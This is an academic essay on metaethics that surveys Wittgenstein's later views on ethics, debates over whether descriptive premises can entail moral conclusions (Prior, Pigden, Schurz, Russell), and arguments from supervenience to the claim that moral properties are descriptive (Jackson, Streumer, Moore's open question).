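It is also doubtful that relative and absolute are the only two senses. Relative value, as Wittgenstein describes it, depends on a standard fixed in advance, and a person can excuse himself by not caring about it. A judgement can have one of these features without the other. A surgeon who says "I know I operate badly, but I don't want to operate any better" falls short of a standard that her profession has fixed, and nobody would say that this was all right. The absolute part may be a separate duty to her patients, but that has to be argued case by case. Smoking is bad for a smoker who has never made health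 his goal, yet it would be odd to say that he ought to feel guilty if he harms nobody else.

The definition of absolute good in terms of guilt also leaves out bad events that nobody need feel guilty about, such as a death in an earthquake. Wittgenstein's account of the absolute sense fits "ought" much better than it fits "bad".

Wittgenstein rejects any meaningful analysis of moral words because it is meaningful, which begs the question against anyone who thinks analysis could bring out what those words mean. Waismann recorded him saying in 1930 that he would reject any account of value "not indeed because the explanation is false but because it is an explanation".

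Wittgenstein may not have meant this as an argument. In the same conversation he said it was essential that he had spoken in the first person at the end of the lecture, where "nothing more can be established". On this reading he was telling his audience what he wanted from the words "absolute value", and other people may want something else. He could also have defended the refusal by saying that someone might be indifferent to any fact an analysis offered. That would give a reason for the refusal, but it would return him to the argument about binding force.

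### What he said later

The lecture ends by comparing language to a cage whose walls people run against. About a year later, according to Waismann, Wittgenstein said "Language is not a cage." He was no more sympathetic to moral theory, though. The philosopher Moritz Schlick had contrasted two theological views, that the good is good because God wills it and that God wills the good because it is good, and thought the second was deeper. Wittgenstein preferred the first because it "cuts off the path" to any explanation of why something is good.

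Rhees reports that in 1942 he asked Wittgenstein whether Brutus's stabbing of Caesar was noble, as Plutarch thought, or exceptionally wicked, as Dante thought. Wittgenstein answered that this was not even something one could discuss. He said that we will never know what went on in Brutus's mind before he decided to do it, and asked what Brutus would have had to feel for us to call killing a friend noble. In the lecture, Wittgenstein had said that a full description of a murderer's psychology would contain no ethical proposition, whereas here he says that we cannot even discuss the ethical question without such a description. The two remarks are consistent, because a judgement can depend on facts whose description does not contain it. But the remark about Brutus makes the comparison with a falling stone seem even less apt.

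Rhees then offered Wittgenstein the case of a man who has concluded that he must either leave his wife or give up his cancer research, and Wittgenstein was willing to discuss this one. A friend might say that the man took his wife from her home and must now stick to her. The man might reply by asking about suffering humanity, which could be an excuse for what he wanted to do anyway. Or he might love his wife deeply and believe he would be no good as a husband without his work. A man with a Christian ethic would regard it as settled that he must stay, and his problem would be how to make the best of it. When someone insists that either this ethic or a Nietzschean one must be correct, Wittgenstein says that we do not know what would decide the matter.

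Wittgenstein returned to this point in 1945. He said that calling Christian ethics the right one amounts to adopting it, and that reality does not correspond to an ethical system in the way it might to a theory in physics. He also rejected the claim that the different systems are all equally right, because he thought it meant nothing. Nor, in his view, would a description of the customs of various tribes be ethics. He compared moral rules to the rules printed inside the lid of a board game, which are neither orders nor a report of how somebody once played.

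Wittgenstein's posthumous *Philosophical Investigations* contains very little about ethics. Stiers (2021), in *Logic and Value in Wittgenstein's Philosophy*, finds only one explicit comment, in section 77. There Wittgenstein likens the search for definitions in ethics and aesthetics to drawing a sharp outline for a picture whose colours merge, where any shape would be as right as any other. He advises asking how we learned the word "good", from what examples and in which language-games (the activities in which people use words). We should then see that it has "a family of meanings". *Wittgenstein on Ethical Concepts* (2013) connects this section with Moore's notes on Wittgenstein's lectures of May 1933.

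Section 77 counts against the lecture in two ways. If "good" has a family of meanings, the lecture's two senses are probably too few. And if a word can get its meaning from the activities in which people use it, we no longer have reason to call moral sentences nonsense just because they do not picture facts. Wittgenstein still rejects a definition of "good", as Moore did with his open-question argument, but now because no single definition would fit the varied ways people use the word.

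Scholars disagree about how much Wittgenstein changed his mind. Stiers argues that his view stayed the same throughout his life, because he always thought a meaningful sentence must have a negation that we can imagine being true. Rhees sees a real change, parallel to the one in his philosophy of logic. In 1929 Wittgenstein listed synonyms to show what they had in common, but later he described different ethical systems to stop people looking for a pure form behind them. The chapter *If there is any value that does have value* takes a middle position. It holds that he would still have sharply distinguished fact from value and denied that an ethical conclusion follows from a factual argument, but could no longer have placed value outside the world.

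The continuity looks stronger if we ask only whether moral judgements describe anything. De Mesel thinks the early Wittgenstein comes very close to non-cognitivism, and quotes a 1931 diary entry that likens an ethical sentence to "an exclamation of admiration". *Wittgenstein on Realism, Ethics and Aesthetics* finds a broadly expressivist view in the later work too, along with "a modest conception of truth".

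In 1945 Wittgenstein told Rhees that "p is true" simply means "p". On that view, anyone who says that the killing was wrong can also say that it is true that the killing was wrong. Wittgenstein could then no longer keep "The killing was wrong" out of a book of "all true propositions that can be made" by denying that it is the kind of thing that can be true. He could still say that an author who wrote it down would be condemning the killing and not just recording it.

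## Whether a description can logically entail an evaluation

If "the killing was wrong" can be true, it can also be the conclusion of an argument, so we can ask whether a book of descriptive sentences would logically entail it. Hume's Law implies that the book would not. In *The autonomy of ethics* (1960), the logician Arthur Prior used ordinary rules of logic to argue that the simple form of the law is false. Later logicians have looked for a version that his argument does not refute, and several have proved one.

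### Prior's tea-drinkers

Pigden (2025), reviewing the philosopher Gillian Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents Prior's argument as two inferences.

Tea-Drinker 1:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Tea-Drinker 2:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
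- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both inferences are valid. An "either-or" sentence is true if at least one of its halves is true, so the popularity of tea is enough to make the conclusion of Tea-Drinker 1 true. In Tea-Drinker 2, the premises rule out one half, so the other half must be true.

The simple form of Hume's Law fails whether or not the "either–or" sentence is moral. If it is moral, Tea-Drinker 1 has a non-moral premise and a moral conclusion. If it is not, Tea-Drinker 2 has two non-moral premises and a plainly moral conclusion.

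One reply is that the "either–or" sentence is mixed, and so neither descriptive nor normative. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, proved a version of the law that treats such sentences this way. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that this version leaves out too much. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is equivalent to "either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", so it counts as mixed too, and so does "every citizen ought to vote". These are ordinary moral claims, and people meant the law to cover them.

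Some logicians reject the rule of inference behind Tea-Drinker 2 because they think premises must be relevant to a conclusion in a way the rule does not ensure. Lloyd Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), shows that the problem returns without that rule. Suppose the "either–or" sentence is non-moral, as it must be if Tea-Drinker 1 is consistent with the law, and that the negation of a non-moral sentence is always non-moral. The negation of the "either–or" sentence entails "it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot". By the law, this entailed sentence is non-moral too, and so is its negation, which amounts to "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Weiss (2024), in *A relevant framework for barriers to entailment*, still sees promise in logics of this kind, and proves that in some of them no "ought"-free sentence entails a sentence that begins with "it ought to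 be that". But the "either–or" sentence does not begin that way, so its status remains open.

Brown (2015) argues in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that Prior refutes the law only if the law concerns each premise separately. Telling someone "you are either a genius or an idiot" is not offensive, and neither is telling him "you are no genius", but telling him both is. Brown holds that the premises of Tea-Drinker 2 are likewise moral only in combination. On his version of the law, premises that are non-moral when taken together never entail a moral conclusion.

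"There are no Australians" entails "all Australians are morally depraved", because there would be no exceptions. Brown therefore has to count the claim about depravity as non-moral. He explains that it seems moral because anyone who makes it will normally convey that there are some Australians and that they are depraved. But by the same reasoning, "every citizen ought to vote" is non-moral, since it follows from "no one is a citizen", and that is hard to accept.

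If Brown is right, checking Wittgenstein's book one sentence at a time couldn't show that it contains no ethics. Humberstone quotes an example from the philosopher Toomas Karmo. "Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere" only reports what Alfie says, and "everything Alfie says is true" doesn't look moral either. Together they entail that everyone ought to be sincere.

### Conclusions with replaceable parts

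Pigden published his own repair of Hume's Law in 1989. It develops the old principle, which Hume's logic professor taught, that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing absent from the premises. Tea-Drinker 1 is a counterexample to that principle as well as to Hume's Law, since its conclusion mentions New Zealanders and its premise does not. Pigden proved the weaker principle that if a non-logical term occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it with any other term of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid.

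In Tea-Drinker 1, for example, we can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument stays valid. Pigden concludes that the sentence containing the moral phrase is not really moral when it is the conclusion of that argument. In Tea-Drinker 2, the phrase already occurs in a premise, and replacing it only in the conclusion would make the argument invalid. So neither argument takes us from non-moral premises to a conclusion in which a moral term affects whether the argument is valid.

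The principle also applies outside morality. For example, nobody can deduce a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention them. But logical words have to be an exception. "Tea-drinking is common" entails "it is not the case that tea-drinking is not common". The word "not" is new in the conclusion, yet we cannot replace it with just anything and keep the inference valid. Pigden therefore has to deny that "ought" is a logical word, although deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats it as one.

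Gerhard Schurz, whose main work on the problem appeared in 1997, does treat "ought" as a logical word. He proved that if "ought" occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace whatever stands inside the "ought" and the argument will still be valid. Tea-Drinker 1, for example, remains valid if we change its conclusion to "either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be praised and pampered". Likewise, Vranas's "no one is a citizen" entails that every citizen ought to vote, but also that every citizen ought to refrain from voting and that every citizen ought to murder.

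Schurz has to say in advance which words are normative, and the two sides often disagree about this. According to Pigden, Schurz's result also does not cover logics with bridging principles, which connect "ought" with something descriptive. If "ought" implies "can", the fact that someone cannot donate blood entails that it is not the case that she ought to donate blood. The inference becomes invalid if we replace "donate blood" in the conclusion with "repay the loan", because she may be able to repay it.

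### Keeping the facts and changing the ideal

Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021) classifies sentences by what can change their truth value, not by the words they contain. In her logic, a model is a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. At least one world is ideal, which she calls "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every ideal world, and "it is permissible that p" is true if p is true in at least one.

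Take a model with only two worlds. In the actual world, a man stabs his guest and the neighbours disapprove. In the other world he goes to bed, and the neighbours have nothing to disapprove of. We can keep all of this the same and change only which world is ideal:

| Sentence | Only the other world is ideal | Only the actual world is ideal | Both are ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stabs his guest | true | true | true |
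| The neighbours disapprove | true | true | true |
| It is possible that he does not stab his guest | true | true | true |
| He ought not to stab his guest | true | false | false |
| It is permissible for him to stab his guest | false | true | true |

Russell calls a sentence normative if, in at least one model, it is true but we could make it false by changing only which worlds are ideal. All other sentences count as descriptive here. The same definitions apply to sets of sentences. A sentence can therefore contain "ought" without being normative. For example, "Either he ought to repay the loan or it is not the case that he ought to" is true in every model, so no change of ideal worlds can make it false.

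Her theorem is that a descriptive set of premises does not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true and stays true however we change the ideal worlds.

Suppose the condition does not hold. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some choice of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true under that choice. The resulting model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

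In the table, the facts about the stabbing are true in all three columns, but "he ought not to stab his guest" is false in two of them. So those facts do not entail that he ought not to do it.

The premise of Tea-Drinker 1 is descriptive. Its conclusion is normative, because a change of ideal worlds can make it false in a model where tea-drinking is rare and all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But in any model where the premise is true, tea-drinking is common, so no such change can make the conclusion false. The argument therefore falls under the "unless" clause. Tea-Drinker 2 does not need the clause, because its "either–or" premise is normative by Russell's definition, and so is the set of its two premises.

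Russell accepts half of Prior's case. Tea-Drinker 1 is, by her classification, an example of a descriptive premise entailing a normative conclusion. The unrestricted law is therefore false, and she proves a law with exceptions.

### "Ought" implies "can"

George Mavrodes proposed a more troubling counterexample in 1964. Many philosophers accept that if a person ought to do something, she can do it. It follows that if she cannot do it, it is not the case that she ought to. In the version that Christopher John Searle discusses in *Barriers to Entailment by Gillian Russell* (2024), Ali cannot donate blood, so it is not the case that Ali ought to. The premise looks descriptive, but the conclusion looks normative.

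Pigden can answer that the argument is not valid by logic alone, since he recognises only first-order logic, the logic of words like "not", "or" and "all". Russell thinks this notion of entailment is too strict for a dispute about "is" and "ought". Another possible objection is that "it is not the case that Ali ought to" merely denies a norm and is not itself normative. Russell replies that the same assumptions support an argument without negation, from "this is bound to happen" to "this is permissible".

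Her own answer is that the argument is valid, has a normative conclusion, and falls under the "unless" clause. If Ali cannot donate blood, there is no possible world in which Ali does. Every ideal world is a possible world, so however we choose the ideal worlds, Ali does not donate in any of them, and it is false that Ali ought to donate.

Russell compares the law with a similar thesis about words like "I" and "here" to show that she did not invent this clause to save the law. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every truth that can be stated without such words. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither can deduce which of them he is. Yet if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain". We expected the gods to be unable to deduce "I" sentences because the truth of such a sentence varies with the speaker, but this one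 is true whichever god says it. In the same way, whether Ali ought to donate does not vary with the norms once we know that Ali cannot.

Humberstone worries that the clause exempts too many inferences. The theorem holds for any division of sentences that has the right form, including silly ones. One can use it to "prove" that no universal premise entails that something has a certain property. "Everything is red, so something is red" is an obvious counterexample, but the clause exempts it. He suggests that a clause meant for marginal cases may be a "gaping hole".

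This shows that the theorem alone does not establish a significant barrier, since that depends on which inferences the clause exempts. Suppose some consistent descriptive premises entail that a person ought to do something, and the action is itself described without any "ought". By the theorem, the conclusion must hold for every choice of ideal worlds, including each choice on which only one world is ideal. So the person does it in every possible world in the model. Descriptive premises can therefore entail a duty, but only one that nobody could fail to carry out. As Vranas notes, logicians disagree about whether to count these as duties. Under the clause, descriptive premises can also release people from duties, as in Ali's case, but a description of the stabbing cannot entail a duty not to stab, because the man could and did stab his guest.

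### The complaint that the theorem is trivial

The proof takes only a few lines, and critics have called the result trivial. Philosophie Delor's *How to Prove Hume's Law*, a satirical blog post, compares it to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If we define normative sentences as those whose truth depends on which worlds are ideal, and descriptive sentences as those whose truth does not, it is no surprise that descriptive sentences do not entail normative ones.

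Humberstone quotes Russell's reply to people who find the theorem too simple to be interesting. Russell points out that Hume's Law was always an informal principle that untrained people could grasp, not an esoteric piece of mathematics, so the theorem's simplicity is to its credit. This answers a mathematician who wanted a harder proof, but not the complaint that the result is already in the definition.

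A workable definition of "normative" was hard to find. If every sentence containing "ought" is normative, Tea-Drinker 1 is a counterexample to Hume's Law. Restall and Russell's 2010 definition required that in every model where a normative sentence is true, some change could make it false. That excluded "every citizen ought to vote". The new definition requires this of only one model, so it includes the sentence about citizens, but it makes the "unless" clause necessary. Prior's argument seemed to show that no division of sentences into two classes could satisfy Hume's Law. Russell found a division that sorts most sentences as people would expect and leaves only a narrow set of exceptions.

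Another part of the blog post's complaint is that "this ought to be done" might just be short for "this promotes a certain goal". If so, the facts settle which worlds are ideal, and the ideal worlds can't change while the facts stay the same. Russell's models are built on the assumption that the facts and the ideal worlds can vary independently. This is reasonable as an assumption about the logical form of "ought" sentences, but it is not an argument against someone who thinks "ought" has a factual meaning.

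Russell claims an advantage over Schurz because she needs no list of normative words. That is true of her definition, but anyone who applies it to English has to decide how to translate each sentence into her logic, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a translation is right. If we translate "he ought not to have done it" with the "ought" operator, it is normative. If we translate "it was treacherous" as a basic sentence with no internal structure, it is automatically descriptive, because changing the ideal worlds never affects basic sentences.

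### What the theorem leaves open

Christopher Searle concludes from Russell's book that the debate about deriving an "ought" from an "is" "should now be closed". Pigden also admires the book and accepts its proof, even though it competes with his own. But he concludes, more carefully, that the proof does not support the view that value claims are not factual or lack a truth value.

His reason is that the same method proves barriers between kinds of claim that everybody regards as factual, such as particular and universal claims. "Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add to a model. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model containing only those two, but becomes false when we add Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross, who did not flee there. So the facts about Burgess and Maclean do not entail the universal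 claim, yet nobody infers from this that universal claims express attitudes.

A similar barrier prevents claims about the past and present from entailing claims about the future. Russell keeps a model's past and present fixed and swaps its actual future for another possible one. This can make "there will be a climate catastrophe" false, but it cannot change the truth of "Moore was an Apostle", which says that G. E. Moore belonged to a Cambridge society. Pigden shows that Prior's dilemma arises here too, with "either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe". The abstract of Russell's *Barriers to entailment* describes these other barriers as almost platitudes. If they are, Hume's Law should be less controversial than it is. It also proves less than non-cognitivists might hope, because moral realists can accept the theorem too. Non-cognitivists can treat a choice of ideal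 worlds as a standard that someone accepts, while realists can say that one choice is correct.

The theorem also covers only entailments that hold because of logical form, not inferences that depend on the meanings of words, like the one from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Some moral inferences could depend on word meanings in this way. Philippa Foot suggested one in 1958, from "this caused offence by indicating lack of respect" to "this was rude", and John Searle proposed another in 1964 that begins with a promise. Russell discusses arguments in ordinary language in the last part of her book, but a theorem about "ought" cannot settle whether the meaning of "rude" or "promise" includes an evaluation.

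Russell's logic contains "ought" and "permissible" but not "good" or "bad", so it does not directly cover the claim that a death in an earthquake was bad. One could presumably prove a parallel result by ranking worlds from better to worse, then changing the ranking while keeping the facts fixed. That proof would also assume that logic allows the facts and the ranking to vary independently.

Many philosophers believe that two acts alike in every descriptive respect must be alike morally. Some have thought this threatens Hume's Law, because the facts would then necessitate the moral verdict. Pigden replies that a statement such as "if a killing has these features, it is wrong" would not be a truth of logic even if it were necessarily true. So a complete description of the killing could necessitate the verdict without logically entailing it.

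## Whether the facts can fix a value without stating it

If a complete description of the killing necessitates the verdict, the facts fix whether the killing was wrong. Philosophers call the thesis behind this the *supervenience* of the ethical on the descriptive, and almost all accept some version of it. Frank Jackson argues that it implies that wrongness is itself a descriptive property. If he is right, Wittgenstein's book of all the facts would describe every feature of the killing without using the word "wrong".

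### Alike in every descriptive respect

In *Comments On Van Roojen*, Jackson and Pettit (1995) state the thesis that any two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. The thesis is *global* because it compares whole worlds, so it allows the wrongness of a stabbing to depend on what happened years earlier or far away. The descriptive facts include how people do and would respond to things, so a follower of Hume who thinks that vice depends on the feelings of spectators can accept the thesis.

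Unlike the global thesis, a weaker thesis that compared only acts within the same world would allow two otherwise identical worlds to differ in which acts are right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* points out, the right acts could be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in the other.

It is hard to say what "descriptively" should cover. If it covers every respect, the thesis is trivial, because an ethical difference is itself a difference in some respect. If it covers only natural facts, two worlds might match and still differ ethically because of what supernatural beings do in one of them. Using "non-ethical" instead raises a problem if, as some philosophers think, goodness just is pleasantness. Two worlds that differed only in how much pleasure they contained would then differ only ethically.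 Jackson therefore defines the base as whatever descriptive words can pick out. This definition has the same difficulty with words like "guest", and a language might also lack words for some differences that matter.

### Why most philosophers accept it, and who does not

Suppose a bank manager wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could match hers in how much she took, how she took it, the trust her customers had in her, and every consequence, and yet be right. The same is true of a genocide or an insult to a neighbour's hat. A general thesis explains all these cases: acts that are alike in every factual respect must also be alike in value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a further reason for it, that we accept arbitrary variation in physical facts but not in right and wrong.

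Expressivists, like other non-cognitivists, cannot take talk of ethically different worlds at face value. They can accept a similar claim about judgements, that anyone who judges two cases differently while believing them exactly alike makes a mistake. R. M. Hare's explanation was that moral talk is partly meant to teach other people our standards, and nobody can learn a standard that has no recognisable pattern. Critics reply that this purpose requires consistency only across situations people might actually face, not across every possible world.

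Simon Blackburn, another expressivist, used supervenience against realists. No natural description of a stabbing settles by its meaning whether the stabbing is wrong, so we can conceive of it either way. Yet we cannot conceive of two exactly similar stabbings of which only one is wrong. Blackburn thought that realists could not explain this pattern. Naturalists have an answer, since wrongness can hardly vary independently of the natural properties if it is one of them. Non-naturalists find the pattern harder to explain. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, describes a familiar but problematic picture in which God first creates everything natural and then has to add the moral properties, along with laws connecting them to the natural ones. It is unclear why God could not have added different laws.

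A few philosophers reject the thesis or doubt the case for it. Alison Hills suggests that distaste keeps us from trying to imagine an exact copy of an atrocity that is not wrong. She thinks we can conceive of two worlds that differ only ethically, because we can imagine that a kindly meant lie is permissible as easily as that it is not. Anandi Hattiangadi argues similarly from the fact that utilitarianism and Kantianism both seem conceivable. Both arguments seem to confuse being unsure which of two things is true with each being possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium. She can imagine that it is 100 or that it is 110, but she does not conclude that plutonium could have either number.

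Gideon Rosen's challenge to supervenience is harder to dismiss. He thinks moral principles are necessary, but in a weaker sense than that in which water is necessarily H2O. They would still hold if any ordinary fact were different, but they fail in some very remote possible worlds, including worlds that match ours in every other respect. This view keeps nearly everything that made supervenience attractive. But it implies that a parent's love for her child might have been evil even if nothing else were different, and it is hard to believe that parents are merely lucky that their love isn't evil. In *Standing up for supervenience*, Streumer (2024) argues more generally that denying supervenience is less plausible than denying the premises used against it.

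Roberts also notes, in *The Truth in the Truth in Particularism*, that there may be no single version of supervenience that all metaethicists accept. This matters to Jackson's argument because it depends on a particular version.

### From supervenience to identity

Jackson's argument, which he gave in full in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), has six steps:

1. Two worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically.
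2. For each possible world there is a sentence, in purely descriptive words, that describes it completely.
3. Take all the worlds where some ethical sentence is true, such as "the killing was wrong", and join their descriptions with "or". This makes one very long sentence (a *disjunction*) that contains only descriptive words.
4. The ethical sentence and the long sentence are true in exactly the same worlds.
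5. In the same way, there is a long descriptive predicate that applies, in every possible world, to all the wrong acts and to nothing else. It is *necessarily coextensive* with "is wrong".
6. Necessarily coextensive predicates ascribe the same property. So being wrong is the property that the long predicate ascribes.

The fourth step holds in both directions. If the ethical sentence is true in a world, that world's description is one of those we joined, so the long sentence is true there too. If the long sentence is true in a world, that world is descriptively identical to one of the listed worlds, so by supervenience the ethical sentence is true there too. Jackson and Pettit say that each sentence "entails" the other, but their reasoning shows only that the two are true in the same possible worlds. This means that the facts fix the value, not that they entail it by logical form, so it does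 not threaten Hume's Law.

For example, a man burns down his barn, and only three facts can vary: whether a person is asleep in it, whether a horse is in it, and whether the man knows what is in it. That gives eight possible worlds. Suppose the burning is wrong in three of them.

| World | A person is asleep in the barn | A horse is in the barn | The man knows what is in the barn | The burning is wrong |
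|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Joining the descriptions of worlds 1, 3 and 5 gives this sentence:

The man knows what is in the barn, and it contains a sleeping person, a horse, or both.

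The sentence contains no ethical word, and it is true in exactly the cases where burning the barn is wrong. It is equivalent to a much shorter sentence, "The man knows what is in the barn, and there is a person or a horse in it."

Supervenience does not guarantee that a short version exists. There are 256 ways to mark eight worlds as "wrong" or "not wrong", and supervenience allows all of them, because no two rows describe the same facts. It would rule out a ninth world with the same facts as world 1 but a different verdict. Someone who thought the burning was wrong only in worlds 2, 7 and 8 could write out a disjunction just as easily. We can't use this procedure to find out which acts are wrong, because we have to know the verdicts before we can choose the rows.

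### Whole worlds and single acts

Because the barn example contains only one act, it hides a gap in the argument. Jackson's supervenience thesis compares worlds, but "is wrong" applies to acts, and a world may contain many. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, argues that the fifth step does not follow from Jackson's thesis, though it does follow from stronger ones that he considers more dubious.

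The step could fail in a world made of two halves that are exactly alike, with one stabbing in each. Suppose that only one of the stabbings is wrong, and that every world with the same facts also contains one wrong stabbing and one innocent one. In a sense, all these worlds are ethically alike. But no descriptive predicate is true of one stabbing and false of the other, so none can apply to just the wrong acts.

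Suikkanen rebuilds the argument on the thesis that two possible acts with the same natural properties, including their relations to everything else, have the same moral properties. He notes that a non-naturalist could reject this thesis and keep the global one, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to. The bank manager example was already about single acts, and the idea that an innocent stabbing could have the same natural properties as a wrong one seems no easier to accept when both occur in the same world than when they occur in different worlds.

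The global thesis also works if we define it more strictly, as Robert Stalnaker did. Leuenberger (2018) explains in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility* that, on this definition, if a pairing of the things in one world with the things in another, or in the same world, preserves all their descriptive properties and relations, it must also preserve their ethical properties. In the world with two matching halves, we can pair each stabbing with the other, so they must be ethically alike. Williamson found a real gap, but most people who accept supervenience can fill it without giving up anything they believe.

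### Whether anyone could give the description

For real acts, the disjunction would have infinitely many parts, each describing an entire world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such equivalences "gruesome". Nobody could utter or understand one, so in an ordinary sense it is not a description of anything. Jackson can reply that his argument is about which properties exist, and that a property can exist even if no one can finish stating the predicate for it. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, rejects the argument on other grounds but does not object to the infinitely long predicate.

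Leuenberger questions whether the disjunction exists even in an idealised language that allows infinitely long sentences. He gives a simpler example using the cutlery on a table. In ordinary first-order logic, with only the words "fork" and "knife", we can say that there are 17 of each, or that there are either 17 of each or 18 of each. But we cannot say in this way that there are as many forks as knives, because that would take a clause for every number, and sentences in this logic are finite.

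An infinitary language removes that limit and lets us join any *set* of sentences. But some collections are too big to be sets. Leuenberger argues that the collection of world-descriptions is one of them, because for any possible world there could be a bigger one with more duplicates of the things in it. If so, the long disjunction may not be available in any such language. He constructs a relation that supervenes globally on others and proves that no formula of the infinitary language defines it.

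His example is not an ethical one, and "wrong" might still have a definition, even a short one. If utilitarianism is true, for instance, it could be defined as "fails to maximise happiness". But the result still shows that supervenience alone does not guarantee a descriptive predicate for every ethical one. Someone could allow disjunctions of collections that are too big to be sets, but the simplest way of doing this leads to a version of Russell's paradox. Leuenberger describes a more careful way, but objects that what it produces is not really a definition, because we cannot substitute it for the defined word in every sentence.

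Elson (2019), in *Can Streumer Simply Avoid Supervenience?*, discusses Bart Streumer's attempt to show that normative properties are descriptive without relying on the disjunction or on supervenience. Streumer first assumes that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness. On that assumption, "is right" is necessarily coextensive with a short descriptive predicate, and the two ascribe the same property. He adds that whether normative properties are descriptive cannot depend on which moral theory is true, so we can drop the assumption about happiness and keep the conclusion. Elson replies that the argument depends on the word "necessarily". A theory that covers only right acts in the actual world would not give necessary coextension, and any theory that does give it already implies supervenience.

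### Triangular and trilateral

A closed straight-sided figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Nothing could be one without being the other, yet having three angles seems to be a different property from having three sides. Non-naturalists use pairs like this against the last step of Jackson's argument. Another pair, which Suikkanen lists, is being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4.

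Streumer and Jackson deny that these are pairs of properties. Stratton-Lake (2018) reports in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction* that Streumer takes properties to be "ways objects can be", and thinks this makes necessary coextension the right test of identity. Every way for a figure to be triangular, for example, is also a way for it to be trilateral. Streumer and Jackson add that we can invent endless predicates that apply to the same things in every world, and that giving each its own property would produce absurdly many properties. Jackson and Pettit take a similar view of equilateral and equiangular triangles, saying that the arguments for two properties are really about our concepts.

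Non-naturalists can resist the charge of extravagance by holding that only some of these predicates ascribe different properties. Suikkanen thinks the two sides are then just trading intuitions. He proposes to settle the matter by asking whether the properties themselves share all their properties, as they must if they are identical. A non-naturalist might say that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it, whereas falling under one of infinitely many world-descriptions is no reason for anything. A naturalist will answer that if these are one property, it gives the same reason under either name. The test does not seem to settle this case.

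Campbell Brown argued that we should believe in only as many properties as we need to tell possibilities apart. If ethics supervenes on the descriptive facts, ethical properties beyond the descriptive ones don't help us do this. Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument*, replies that this argument proves too much. Suppose that God exists in every possible world and necessarily believes all and only truths. Then in every possible world, the same things are true and believed by God, so at least one of these two properties would be redundant, and by Brown's rule there could not be both such a God and any truths. Few people would think this a good refutation of theism. People may also have other reasons to believe in a property. For example, some say they can simply see that certain events are bad.

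Streumer argues that normative properties would have to be descriptive, argues separately that they could not be, and concludes that there are none, which would mean that nothing is right or wrong. Few who use the first argument would welcome that conclusion. Stratton-Lake replies that we are surer that some acts are wrong than we are of any theory about when properties are identical, so we should give up the theory. But a naturalist could keep the theory and reject Streumer's second argument instead. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, defends the counterexamples against Streumer and argues that naturalists too have reason to reject the test.

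Jackson has been more cautious than Streumer, calling necessary coextension a "strong but not apodictic" reason to identify properties. The result also depends heavily on what a property is. If a property is only a way of dividing up the possibilities, wrongness is a descriptive property, but this means little more than that cases cannot differ ethically without differing descriptively. Non-naturalists who accept supervenience already accept this. If properties can be necessarily coextensive but distinct, as triangularity and trilaterality seem to be, the last step, from coextension to identity, fails.

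### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore tried to show directly that no descriptive property is goodness. If "good" meant "pleasant", for example, asking whether a pleasant experience is good would be the same as asking whether a pleasant experience is pleasant, which nobody needs to ask. But someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore thought the question would stay open whatever descriptive phrase replaced "pleasant". He concluded that goodness is a simple property that we cannot define.

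The argument applies easily to the barn example. A reader can learn that the barn held a person or a horse, and that the man knew this, and still ask whether he did wrong. Her question is meaningful even if she is quite sure of the answer.

One weakness of Moore's argument is that a correct definition need not be obvious. People can use a word competently for years and still find a good definition of it informative, so a question may feel open to someone who has not thought hard enough about what she means. The more influential reply returns to water and H2O. "This is H2O, but is it water?" was once a sensible question, but it would have been a mistake to infer that being water and being H2O are two properties. The question's openness showed that people had two *concepts*, or ways of thinking, of the same thing. By the same reasoning, Moore's question shows at most that the concept of goodness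 differs from every descriptive concept, which leaves open whether goodness itself is a descriptive property.

Some philosophers accept both claims. Majors reports that the expressivist Allan Gibbard thinks Moore was right about moral concepts and naturalists are right that there are no non-natural properties. For Gibbard, to think that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it, and no descriptive thought amounts to a plan. But a person with a plan for every possible situation would always choose acts with some natural feature or other, and joining these features with "or" gives a natural property that all and only the chosen acts have. Gibbard's argument ends the same way as Jackson's.

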